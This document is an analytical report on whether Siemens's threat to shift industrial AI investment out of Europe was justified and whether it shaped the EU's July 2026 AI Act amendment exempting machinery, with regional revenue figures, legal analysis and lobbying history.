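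Machine builders had until August 2027 to comply, but some could lose the right to check their own products because the standards were missing. The maker of a hand-loaded press can normally avoid an outside check by following machinery standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the maker of a press with high-risk AI could avoid one only if it also followed harmonised standards covering all the Act's technical requirements. Until those standards existed, the manufacturer would have needed a testing body, and few were ready to do the work.

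Uncertainty also burdens companies before a law applies. Suppose that in April 2026 a company was designing a press for sale in late 2027. It could treat the camera as high-risk and perhaps pay for tests and documents it did not need. It could assume the camera was exempt and risk having to collect new training data shortly before launch. Or it could leave the AI out and use an ordinary light curtain, which stops the press when something breaks a beam. None of the published estimates includes the value of products that companies delayed or abandoned because of this uncertainty.

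CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, allowing companies to rely on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, but to avoid a testing body, the maker of the press would also have needed standards on matters such as training data, human oversight and robustness.

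## Whether regulation decides where Siemens invests

Siemens had reasons to invest in the United States and China that were unrelated to EU law. It sells almost twice as much in the United States as in Germany, it recruits AI managers from American technology companies, and it is designing products specifically for Chinese customers. Regulation may have been another reason, but nothing Siemens has published shows how much it mattered. Siemens would also escape less EU law by moving AI development out of Europe than Busch's remarks imply, because the AI Act and the Data Act apply to products on the EU market wherever companies develop them.

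### The size of the €1 billion

Spread evenly over three years, the €1 billion AI investment comes to about €333 million a year. Siemens spent €29 billion on research and development over the five years to September 2025, according to *The Next Stage of Growth* (Thomas, 2025), a speech by its finance chief at the time. That averages €5.8 billion a year. The annual AI investment is about 6 percent of that average and about 5 percent of the most recent annual figure, €6.56 billion (Siemens, *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025*, 2025).

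If the whole sum came from the research budget, "most" of it would be 2.5 to 5 percent of Siemens's annual research spending. The company spends far more on acquisitions, which cost it €14.2 billion in fiscal 2025, mostly for two American software firms, Altair and Dotmatics.

The €1 billion also works out at about €220,000 a year for each of the 1,500 AI experts Siemens counted in November 2025, so much of it could be pay for people the company already employs. Siemens said only that these experts work "across the company", so the count doesn't show how much of the work already happens in America.

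A small share of the budget can still matter a great deal, because engineers who build a new product tend to build its successors. A country that loses the first AI team may therefore lose later ones. Busch did not threaten to move Siemens's research out of Europe, though some headlines about his interview could give that impression.

Siemens's revenue in fiscal 2025, which included its medical technology subsidiary Siemens Healthineers, shows why the United States would rank high in any plan.

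| Region | Revenue, € billion | Share of total | Change on the year before, without currency and portfolio effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, former Soviet states, Africa, Middle East | 36.9 | 47% | +5% |
| of which Germany | 11.6 | 15% | +3% |
| Americas | 25.8 | 33% | +10% |
| of which United States | 22.1 | 28% | +11% |
| Asia and Australia | 16.2 | 21% | −1% |
| of which China | 7.1 | 9% | −9% |

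Siemens's workforce is distributed differently from its revenue. Germany has about 86,000 of its 318,000 employees, or 27 percent, but brings in only 15 percent of revenue. In the United States, Siemens had just over 45,000 employees in March 2025, about 14 percent of the total, and has since reported more than 50,000. The U.S. share of its sales is about twice the U.S. share of its staff, so Siemens might hire there simply to be closer to its customers. The earnings release does not break down research spending by country.

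### What draws Siemens to the United States

In March 2025, thirteen months before Busch's threat, Siemens announced that it was increasing its American investments by more than $10 billion. Nearly all of that was the price of Altair, a Michigan simulation software company that Siemens had agreed to buy the previous October. The only other amount specified was $285 million for two factories in Texas and California, which Siemens expected to create more than 900 jobs.

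So the headline figure was mostly a deal already five months old, and the money went to Altair's shareholders. The deal bought existing technology and staff and moved no work out of Germany. Siemens said the purchase would give it the world's most complete range of AI-supported design and simulation software, and it did not mention European rules. The announcement is also a reason for caution about the €1 billion, because in it Siemens presented earlier commitments as part of a new total.

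The two factories make electrical equipment, much of it for data centers. Tariffs are one reason to make such equipment in America. Busch told shareholders in February 2026 that Siemens's worldwide presence helps it cushion tariffs and trade restrictions (Busch 2026, *The Next Stage of Growth*). But tariffs apply to imported switchgear and trains but not to software, so they explain the factories much better than they explain an AI development center in Seattle.

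Data centers are the fastest-growing part of Siemens's American business. Revenue from data-center customers grew 40 percent to €2.9 billion in fiscal 2025. *Record Third Quarter* (Busch and Bienert 2026), a speech by Busch and the new finance chief, reports that it rose more than 50 percent to €3.1 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, while orders more than doubled to nearly €6 billion. American orders at Smart Infrastructure, the division that supplies buildings and power grids, rose 81 percent in the third quarter. But Siemens is mainly selling electrical equipment to companies that run AI, which is a different business from developing AI for factories. This demand gives Siemens a strong reason to build factories in Texas, but only an indirect reason to write its AI software in the United States.

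For the AI software itself, the need to hire skilled people better explains where Siemens invests. Siemens hired Vasi Philomin, Amazon's vice president for generative AI, to run its data and AI work, and another former Amazon manager, Manu Parbhakar, to lead a strategy and partnerships team in Silicon Valley. On the cost of such hiring, Peter Koerte, who heads Smart Infrastructure, told Fortune, "You have to write a bigger check than you usually would in Europe" (Forsdick, 2026, *Can Europe’s industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*). The article cites a count by the research platform MacroPolo that found American institutions employ 59 percent of the world's elite AI researchers. If Siemens wants to hire from that group, it will probably spend much of its AI budget in America under any version of the AI Act.

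Koerte also said that one reason the United States and China are ahead of Europe in general is their huge domestic markets. Companies in Europe find it harder to grow, he said, because of "the different languages, regimes, and political systems". His "regimes" may well include regulation. But he was complaining that European countries differ from one another, which is not the problem Busch described in Hannover, and repealing the AI Act would not solve it.

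Siemens's results for fiscal 2026 give little sign that EU rules were holding back the company as a whole. Revenue reached €83.4 billion (Schlegel, *Siemens mit Zahlen*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that profit in the industrial businesses rose 13 percent to a record €13.3 billion, and that Smart Infrastructure's orders grew 40 percent in the last quarter on large data-center deals in the United States and Europe. Busch could fairly answer that these results come mostly from equipment and established software, and that AI rules would harm products the company has yet to sell.

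### What draws it to China

Investment in China is harder to explain by sales. Siemens's revenue there fell from €8.1 billion to €7.1 billion in fiscal 2025, and the company expects its Chinese markets to grow more slowly than its markets overall. Busch told shareholders that Siemens is "investing where markets are growing". By the company's own forecasts, that description fits India well, the United States only moderately and China hardly at all.

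Competition and speed fit the facts better than regulation does. In November 2025 Busch told investors that Siemens had started making "value products" for China, developed "locally and fast", alongside its expensive high-end equipment. Siemens had launched 18 new automation products there in the previous year and planned more than 20 for the next. In February he called the pace "China speed" and said that Siemens would in future sell products developed in China to other countries too. If Siemens expects to face Chinese competitors in other markets, it has a reason to learn to develop products as they do.

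Siemens carried out this plan at the Beijing summit in March 2026. According to All About Industries, more than 2,000 customers and partners attended, and Siemens presented 26 products for the Chinese market, including machine controllers, compact motors with precise position control, and AI applications for improving industrial processes. It extended its partnership with the cloud company Alibaba so that Chinese manufacturers can rent the computing power for Siemens's simulation software instead of buying their own. Siemens also signed an agreement with the Beijing International Data Exchange to build an "industrial trusted data space", where companies can share data under agreed rules.

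That agreement meets a need that Siemens also has in Europe, because its industrial models depend on data that other companies own. The Chinese government also encourages demand through "AI-Plus", a state plan that, according to All About Industries, pushes the country's six million manufacturing companies to adopt AI quickly. Government policy therefore helps explain why Siemens invests in China, but largely because the state promotes AI in factories and arranges access to data, neither of which is the same as having few rules.

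### What Busch told his shareholders

Siemens had made all these commitments before the Hannover interview, so it was already giving priority to the United States and China before April 2026. This agrees with what Busch had told the Financial Times in March. The dates do not show whether regulation influenced the commitments. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, two months before Siemens agreed to buy Altair, and companies had known its broad outline for years. Siemens could have taken the law into account each time without saying so.

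His explanations at the time are better evidence. At the annual meeting on 12 February, ten weeks before he invoked shareholders in Hannover, Busch explained his investments in Germany to them without apparent difficulty. "We're investing. Because we believe in Germany as a business location," he said. His example was a €500 million technology campus in Erlangen, where Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to build their first factory with an "AI brain", a system that continuously analyses production and tests improvements on a digital copy of the factory.

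Busch mentioned neither the AI Act nor the Data Act in that speech or in his November speech to investors, though he did say that the German government wanted to reduce regulation and that Siemens supported its efforts. Chief executives rarely dwell on obstacles when they present record results, so his silence doesn't show that the laws were unimportant to him. But he also had a reason to make them sound decisive in the interview, which he gave at a trade fair the day after the chancellor promised to change them. Someone would conclude from the two speeches alone that markets, talent and partners determined where Siemens invested, but from the interview alone that regulation did.

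Thomas came closer to Busch's complaint in November 2025, when he told investors that "difficult macro and regulatory aspects" were causing uncertainty in the industrial software market. He did not say which regulations he meant, and the most disruptive one that year had been American. In May 2025 the US government required licences for sales of chip-design software to China, which affected Siemens directly because it is one of the three main suppliers. It lifted the requirement in early July.

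### American and Chinese rules for the same product

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act's high-risk requirements for an AI camera that stops a metal press. American safety law puts much of the duty on the employer, who must guard the machine, and a worker injured by a defective design can sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer saves the cost of proving in advance that its training data are good enough, but a court may examine those data after an accident, when much more money is at stake.

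American rules can also be stricter than European ones. Since 1988 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has allowed presses that start their next stroke automatically once a sensor detects that the worker's hands are clear, provided that an approved outside body validates the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, it found that nobody was using it because no organisation had offered to validate the systems. Some European companies also worry about a shortage of testing bodies.

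The difference is greater for data. No general federal law gives the owner of a machine a right to its data, so the manufacturer and the customer settle the matter by contract, as Busch said in March they should be free to do. Some states have passed narrower laws, such as Colorado's, which since 2024 has required makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent repairers the tools and software they need for repairs. But a manufacturer is still much freer to train a model on readings from machines it has sold in Texas than in Bavaria, and this is the clearest legal advantage the United States offers Siemens.

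China's 2023 regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public, so it would mostly not apply to an assistant that Siemens sells to factories. However, a company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China before it sends "important data" abroad, a category the authorities define sector by sector. In March 2024 the regulator exempted data generated in cross-border manufacturing and trade, provided they contain neither personal information nor important data. Busch had praised this kind of exception in Beijing.

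Beijing may also restrict the export of AI itself. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover installing a restricted model overseas but not using it through a website or an app. Factories often want to run AI on their own premises. If Siemens developed a model in China using technology on the final list, it might therefore need a licence to install the model in its own plant in Erlangen. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Still, the proposal, which came after Busch had put China ahead of Europe, creates a risk for his plan to sell products from China in other markets.

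American politics also carries risks. After the November 2026 midterm elections showed growing opposition to data centers, Busch told reporters that Siemens was still counting on the AI boom to continue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Siemens Sees AI Boom Holding Firm Despite Republican Rout in US* (2026).

### What moving a laboratory would change

Article 2 of the AI Act covers every provider that places an AI system on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established" in the EU or outside it. If Siemens sold a car plant in Bavaria a function that stops a robot when a person comes near, and that function counted as high-risk, the Act would apply in the same way whether the engineers worked in Munich or Seattle. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it sells a high-risk system there.

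If engineers in Munich build a high-risk AI function and Siemens sells it only to American plants, the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply, because nobody places it on the EU market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale, apart from tests in real-world conditions. An AI laboratory in Germany would therefore escape few duties under the Act by moving to the United States.

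The Data Act similarly covers connected products on the EU market and their users in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is. A team that wants vibration readings from a milling machine in Bavaria needs the same contract with the workshop whether it is in Seattle or Munich. The Act does not require a contract to train on readings from a machine in Ohio, even if the team is in Munich.

Moving AI development out of the EU can change whether the GDPR applies to the personal data it uses. The GDPR covers work that a company carries out through an establishment in the EU, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. Engineers in Munich who train a camera system on footage of American workers therefore have to comply with it, while engineers in Seattle doing the same work for an American subsidiary generally do not. This is a legal reason to put the laboratory in America if a product learns from pictures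 of people. Busch did not mention it, perhaps because he was arguing that machine data have nothing to do with people.

Busch's case is stronger if it concerns where Siemens sells a product first. A manufacturer with a new safety function can offer it in Texas while the European standards remain unfinished, learn from its first customers, and bring it to Europe later. The engineers who support those customers have to be nearby, and development work may follow them over time. A law that applies only to sales in Europe can therefore still influence where a company hires. Europe would get new products later and perhaps lose jobs, but Siemens would still have to comply with the law on any product it eventually sold there.

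Siemens launched its best-known new AI product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, in Europe before China. It introduced the agent in Hannover in April 2026 and brought it to the Chinese market some months later, at an AI conference in Shanghai. The launch shows that the EU's rules did not delay all industrial AI, but the agent was probably not high-risk, so the AI Act gave Siemens little reason to hold it back in Europe. A product with a safety function, such as the robot, would be a fair test of Busch's argument, but Siemens has not named one that it launched abroad first because of EU law.

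### Evidence from other companies

Research on the GDPR gives some support to the idea that digital regulation moves investment. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law began to apply in May 2018. Relative to American companies, European ones closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. But the data end in September 2018, only about four months after the law began to apply, and some investors may have been waiting to see how the authorities would enforce it. The comparison also cannot distinguish money that left Europe from money that American companies would have attracted anyway.

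Siemens is choosing between its own sites, not between companies as venture investors do, so a study of established companies is more useful here. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared established companies around the world that depended to different degrees on EU customers. Those more exposed to the GDPR lost about 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. Small technology companies had almost twice the average loss of profit, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

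This pattern fits estimates of the AI Act's costs, which are a heavier burden for small companies than for Siemens. The study measured exposure by where a company's customers were, and companies outside Europe that sold there also lost profits, as one would expect if a company cannot escape the law by having its offices elsewhere.

The evidence on the AI Act comes mainly from surveys. In late 2022, before legislators had agreed on the final text, appliedAI and several European AI associations questioned 113 AI startups in the EU for their *AI Act Impact Survey*. Half thought the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16 percent said they were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Companies can say they are considering a move without committing to one, and they know that politicians may read their answers about a pending law. The appliedAI Institute later found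 that startups' funding did not differ between risk classes, which is weak evidence against the startups' concerns. Nobody can measure the effect of the high-risk requirements themselves until they apply.

These studies are of limited help in judging Siemens. The GDPR restricts the use of information about people, and the companies it hurt most depended on consumers. Siemens sells mainly to other businesses and has lawyers, testing experts and long relationships with regulators. But a Munich startup that dislikes the AI Act would have to relocate, while Siemens can put its next fifty AI engineers in Seattle without closing anything in Germany. The AI Act probably harms a large multinational less than a startup, but the multinational can more easily respond by investing elsewhere, and a study of startups or profits would not detect that.

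### Where the AI money went after April 2026

Siemens has still not published a regional split of the €1 billion, so nobody outside the company can say whether the money moved. Forsdick's article restated the plan in October 2026 with the same total and the same three years, but did not mention America's share.

Siemens's announcements since April give mixed evidence about where it is investing. In August, Busch and Bienert reported that hundreds of customers in more than 30 countries had signed up for the Eigen Engineering Agent, compared with about 100 that had tried it before the launch. Siemens had also released Intelligence Center X, a system for coordinating AI agents and connecting them to a company's own data. It was working with HD Hyundai in South Korea on a digital shipyard, under an agreement worth a low triple-digit million sum, and supporting a technology center for shipbuilding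 in Washington. Siemens did not say in these announcements where it does the development work or how much of the €1 billion pays for it.

In Europe, the company was expanding a switchgear factory in Frankfurt and integrating power chips from Infineon, a German semiconductor company, into its circuit breakers. Both projects serve the demand for electricity from AI data centers. They show that Siemens kept investing in Germany, but they are not industrial AI in the sense Busch meant. In the quarter to June 2026, Siemens's revenue rose 11 percent in the Americas and 10 percent in Asia and Australia, but only 6 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Bienert said that capacity utilisation in some key industries, particularly in Europe, was still relatively low. A factory with idle machines is unlikely to order new automation, however the AI Act is amended.

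In November, Siemens raised its medium-term target for annual revenue growth from 6–9 percent to 7–11 percent, and Busch called industrial AI the key to growing faster than the company's markets, according to trend's *Siemens setzt sich nach Rekordjahr höhere Ziele* (2026). If Siemens spends more on AI everywhere, its European teams could grow even if most of the new money went to the United States.

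Germany's share of the €1 billion AI investment could be substantial if it includes part of the spending on Siemens's Erlangen campus. The campus is costing half as much as the whole AI investment, and Siemens plans to try out its most ambitious AI-controlled production there, in its own factory, where it needs no customer's permission to use the data. But if Siemens pays for Erlangen from another budget, it could complete the campus as planned and still send nearly all of the €1 billion to the United States.

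## What the EU changed in 2026, and whether the threat played a part

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, three months after Busch's interview. The high-risk requirements no longer applied directly to AI in machinery, and they were postponed for all products and uses. The EU did not change the Data Act. Parliament and the German government had both asked for the machinery change before Busch spoke, and there is no public evidence that his threat changed anyone's position. Siemens's longer campaign against the AI Act probably contributed, along with lobbying by many other companies.

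### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk requirements to start once standards were available, or at the latest on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The Commission did not propose moving machinery law.

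The member states' ambassadors adopted the Council's position on 13 March 2026 (Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*). Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the table negotiators used to compare the texts, has one column for each institution. Parliament's column deletes Section A of Annex I and moves all its laws to Section B. The Council's column is blank there because governments had proposed no change to the list.

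Parliament and the Council were already bargaining over industrial AI before the Hannover fair opened. By 16 April, Parliament's negotiators had set out their arguments in an unofficial paper, and the Council had made a new offer that they considered too small (Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026)). On 17 April, the Council's secretariat listed transferring the Machinery Regulation as an option. Merz made his promise on 19 April, and Busch gave his interview the next day. On 23 April, governments were reported to have refused to soften the rules.

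Negotiators met on 28 April and ended the talks without a deal early the next morning, after 12 hours. Table.Media reported that the main obstacles were industrial AI and the details of a ban on apps that make fake nude images. Both sides had already accepted the Commission's final dates for the high-risk requirements, IAPP noted, but those dates had no legal force without a deal. The original deadline of 2 August was three months away.

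The next round took nine hours and ended shortly after 4 a.m. on 7 May. The Council accepted the transfer of one product law, the Machinery Regulation. Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The Council approved it on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

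### What the machinery exemption does

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(1) sets the test for whether a system is high-risk, the new Article 60a lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 amend other EU laws and contain transitional and review rules. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, will apply once the product law has its own AI requirements. The change is narrower than described in a Reuters report on Stockopedia, which said negotiators had agreed to "exclude machinery from the AI Act".

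The AI Act therefore still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but no longer what the manufacturer must do about it. Instead, a new paragraph in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to add AI requirements to that law's list of safety requirements by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must also ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements start for AI in other products.

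Manufacturers gain a single procedure. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with accidents at work, they should no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under machinery law. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. That estimate is almost twice the top of the CEPS range for the cost of complying with the whole Act, and it is hard to reconcile with the delegated act, which will bring most of the requirements back. The maker of a press will save on procedure but will probably still have to check whether its training images include gloved hands.

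The exemption also addresses some of its opponents' objections. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had warned that machine builders would escape duties on quality management, incident reporting, monitoring after sale and registration. The Commission must carry over the first three, but it does not have to carry over registration. Unions had asked for a binding guarantee that protection would not fall, and the wording on consistent protection comes close to one.

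But the law leaves two gaps that matter to workers. The Commission may add only "health and safety requirements", so it is unclear how much of the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights it can carry over. Its list also omits Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. EDRi's fear about software that monitors workers is less well founded, because the exemption covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), not those that are high-risk under Annex III.

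The greater danger is that the Commission misses the deadline. The law provides no fallback, so AI in machines would then face only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. The Commission needs to finish the act well before the deadline, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by two more, and manufacturers need time to prepare. When the EU published the Omnibus in July, KAN described the machinery requirements as a task still ahead of the Commission. It is unclear how far the Commission has got since then.

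Until new machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers can show that they meet the AI requirements in machinery law by following the AI Act's general standards. This reduces the risk, which the three governments had raised, that standards bodies would have to start again.

### New dates, overlaps and safety components

Legislators replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates. The high-risk requirements will apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include grid safety, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

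The law also clarifies the rules for AI already on sale. A company that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A supplier of grid software therefore has a good reason to launch before December 2027 and less reason to improve the design afterwards.

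To remove overlaps with the product laws that stayed in Section A, legislators let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already protects people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must do so by 2 August 2027. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* said in May that the Commission would use implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto. The published law instead requires delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block.

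In a statement that the Council of the EU published in June, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadline, which could turn the overlap mechanism into a "one-time exercise". It wanted to be able to act whenever a new overlap appeared. The Commission must also publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product laws a year before the requirements apply to products, and it warned that such an early deadline could make the guidance less reliable. Machine builders can't use the overlap mechanism because their law is no longer in Section A.

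The definition of a safety component changed less than the debate over it suggested. It still tests whether a component has a safety purpose and whether its failure would be dangerous. Legislators excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company that sells software as an optimisation tool therefore still has to work out whether a failure would be dangerous.

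The new wording may help where only property is at risk. The general definition mentions property, but the exception refers only to "health and safety". AI that optimises a machine and could wreck it without hurting anyone may therefore no longer be a safety component, though the text is ambiguous enough that a court could decide otherwise.

The EU also stopped counting an outside check toward a product's high-risk status if the check is required solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This spares some makers of wireless devices from the high-risk requirements.

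### The earlier examples under the new law

| System | Position in April 2026 | Position under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that writes code for machine controllers | Probably not high-risk | Unchanged |
| Model that detects worn bearings in a milling machine | Not high-risk | Unchanged |
| Model that monitors the brake of a hand-loaded press | High-risk on the Commission's reading, with AI Act requirements from August 2027 | Still high-risk on that reading, with requirements through machinery law by August 2028 |
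| Robot's stopping function that keeps learning | High-risk, with AI Act requirements from August 2027 | Still high-risk, with requirements through machinery law by August 2028 |
| The same function, no longer learning and built into the robot | Possibly not high-risk | Unchanged |
| AI that disconnects an overloaded line in a national grid | High-risk, with AI Act requirements from August 2026 | Still high-risk, with AI Act requirements from December 2027 |

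None of these systems changes risk class. The press and the learning robot come under a different law, and the grid operator's supplier gets more time to comply. The exclusion for user assistance and automation makes it slightly more certain that Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent is not high-risk, but it probably wasn't high-risk before either.

The exemption moved to machinery law the kind of AI that is dangerous if it fails, such as a learning function that stops a robot. Most harmless factory software never had to meet the high-risk requirements. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* therefore got the exemption nearly backwards when it described it as covering factory AI "unless a failure could directly endanger health or safety".

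The robot also illustrates a problem the reform left unresolved. The Commission's delegated act will cover only AI that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk. If a stopping function that no longer learns falls outside that article when a manufacturer builds it into the robot, the new machinery requirements will not apply to it either, even though a worker depends on it just as much.

For the press, the new law strengthens the Commission's reading that a machine can meet the condition about outside checks even if its maker is allowed to do the check itself. According to the law's preamble, makers of products with high-risk AI can keep using self-assessment where the product law allows it. That would make little sense if the option to self-assess were enough to keep the AI out of the high-risk class. This part of the preamble is about Section A, which no longer covers machinery, but Article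 6(1) applies to both sections.

The maker of the press also avoids the AI Act's condition that it follow a complete set of AI standards before checking its own product. The same problem may return in 2028, when the machinery standards it follows will have to cover safety requirements on AI. If the AI standards are still incomplete then, the maker may need a testing body after all.

### What Siemens did not get, and how it responded

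Parliament had wanted to move 12 product laws, and the Council accepted one. The other 11 cover toys, boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and diagnostic tests. DIGITALEUROPE complained most about medical devices, whose makers still have to comply with both the AI Act and their sector's law. Siemens has an interest in medical devices through Siemens Healthineers. The Commission had separately proposed changes to the medical device rules in December 2025, and it said the Omnibus did not affect that proposal.

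AI that protects power grids also remains directly under the AI Act. The Omnibus did not change the Data Act, whose reform is in a separate proposal.

Siemens does not appear to have commented publicly on the May agreement. Its most detailed response to the EU's reforms that summer was its June paper on the Data Act. An entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Digital Omnibus / Änderung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/2854 (Data Act)* (2026), shows that the company sent the paper to the Federal Chancellery on 29 June, the day the Council adopted the AI law.

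In the paper, Siemens argued that the Data Act was "diverting AI capabilities away from Europe". Busch had made a similar complaint in Hannover, but the paper gave no sum or destination and directed the complaint at the Data Act. Siemens said competitors outside the EU could freely train AI on product data, while European companies had to negotiate that right with each customer and risked gaps in their data when some refused. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the Data Act also binds foreign manufacturers on products they sell in the EU, and Siemens is as free as they are to use data from machines it sells in America.

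Siemens asked the EU to exempt dealings between businesses from the Act's rules on product data and on switching cloud providers. If that failed, it wanted manufacturers to be allowed to use non-personal product data without a contract, and to charge users for data they now get free. The company argued that business customers negotiate their own terms and don't need the protection consumers do. That is plausible for a carmaker buying a production line, but much less so for a small workshop buying one milling machine, which would lose its right to the machine's data under the exemption.

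In the paper, Siemens also gave a better version of Busch's "complete nonsense" remark, writing that the Act takes its logic largely from rules for consumers and personal data but treats product data "even stricter than personal data". This is wrong in general, but it is right about the rule Siemens most wanted to change, which requires a manufacturer to have a contract before it can use the data.

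Busch did not present the May deal as a solution either. He was still complaining about EU regulation in August, as *trend* reported, and again in November.

### Whether the threat made a difference

The machinery exemption cannot have originated with Busch's threat, because in July 2025 BDI had asked for Annex I to be taken out of the AI Act, and 25 days before the interview Parliament had voted to move machinery. Industry associations were also lobbying the negotiators. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 10 April, called for a quick agreement "with simplification at its core". The threat did not produce the new application dates either, because they were already in the Commission's proposal.

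Busch might still have helped persuade the Council, which opposed any transfer in April and accepted one in May. The timing is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it. Governments were still refusing concessions three days after the interview, and the talks failed nine days after it, so any effect the threat had came later.

Other pressures explain the change at least as well. Without a deal, the requirements for Annex III systems would have applied on 2 August with the necessary standards still missing. Parliament had wanted to move 12 laws but gave up on moving 11 of them. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the machinery transfer as a key German demand that had become one of the main sticking points. Germany had hoped for more, according to government sources quoted by Table.Media, but decided to approve the result.

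Arba Kokalari, Parliament's lead negotiator, called the issue "a major battle" but denied that the exemption was a concession to Germany alone. She told Agence Europe that "many European companies have complained" about confusing rules for machines. Her account is consistent with the many appeals from industry, and Siemens may well have been among the companies she meant. But Parliament had wanted the exemption from the start, so the other governments had to give way to Germany, and Kokalari was not speaking for them. She also had a reason to present the result as a benefit to all of Europe.

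Two news reports give Siemens some of the credit or blame, but neither attributes the result to its threat to invest elsewhere. Reuters reported that the exemption followed calls from businesses such as Siemens and ASML. E&E News' *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* said Siemens had "helped secure" the rollback, and quoted Kim van Sparrentak, who worked on the AI file for the Greens, as saying the company "fought hard against AI rules". Both reports concern Siemens's lobbying in general, which had been public since July 2025. DIGITALEUROPE pointed to a joint letter it had led, signed by more than 50 associations. Lobbyists tend to claim credit and their opponents tend to blame large companies, so these accounts don't settle how much Siemens mattered.

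The lobby records offer little evidence of whether the threat mattered. The Siemens paper in the German register concerns the Data Act, and the company sent it seven weeks after the AI deal. During the negotiations, VDMA, the machine builders' association, had asked for "at least" the Machinery Regulation to move to Section B, and the final law does this. The outcome therefore matches VDMA's request more closely than that of Busch, who had asked for changes to both laws. But written submissions don't show what people say in private. Busch could have discussed his investment plans with Merz long before April, since he was already telling the Financial Times about them in March. Any effect the threat had may have come through such conversations rather than through Bloomberg.

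A few weeks after the deal, the Commission appointed Siemens's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as an unpaid adviser on industrial AI. Four campaign groups asked it to revoke the appointment because they thought he could not be impartial (The Good Lobby, *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest*, 2026). The appointment is evidence that Siemens has good access to the Commission, but it came too late to influence the deal, and the Commission had not proposed the machinery exemption.

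The Data Act is a useful comparison because Busch made the same threat about it as about the AI Act. Parliament and Germany already wanted most of what he asked for on the AI Act, and the EU changed that law within about three months. Germany supported him on the Data Act, but most other governments did not want to go as far, and in early December 2026 manufacturers still needed their customers' agreement to use the data.
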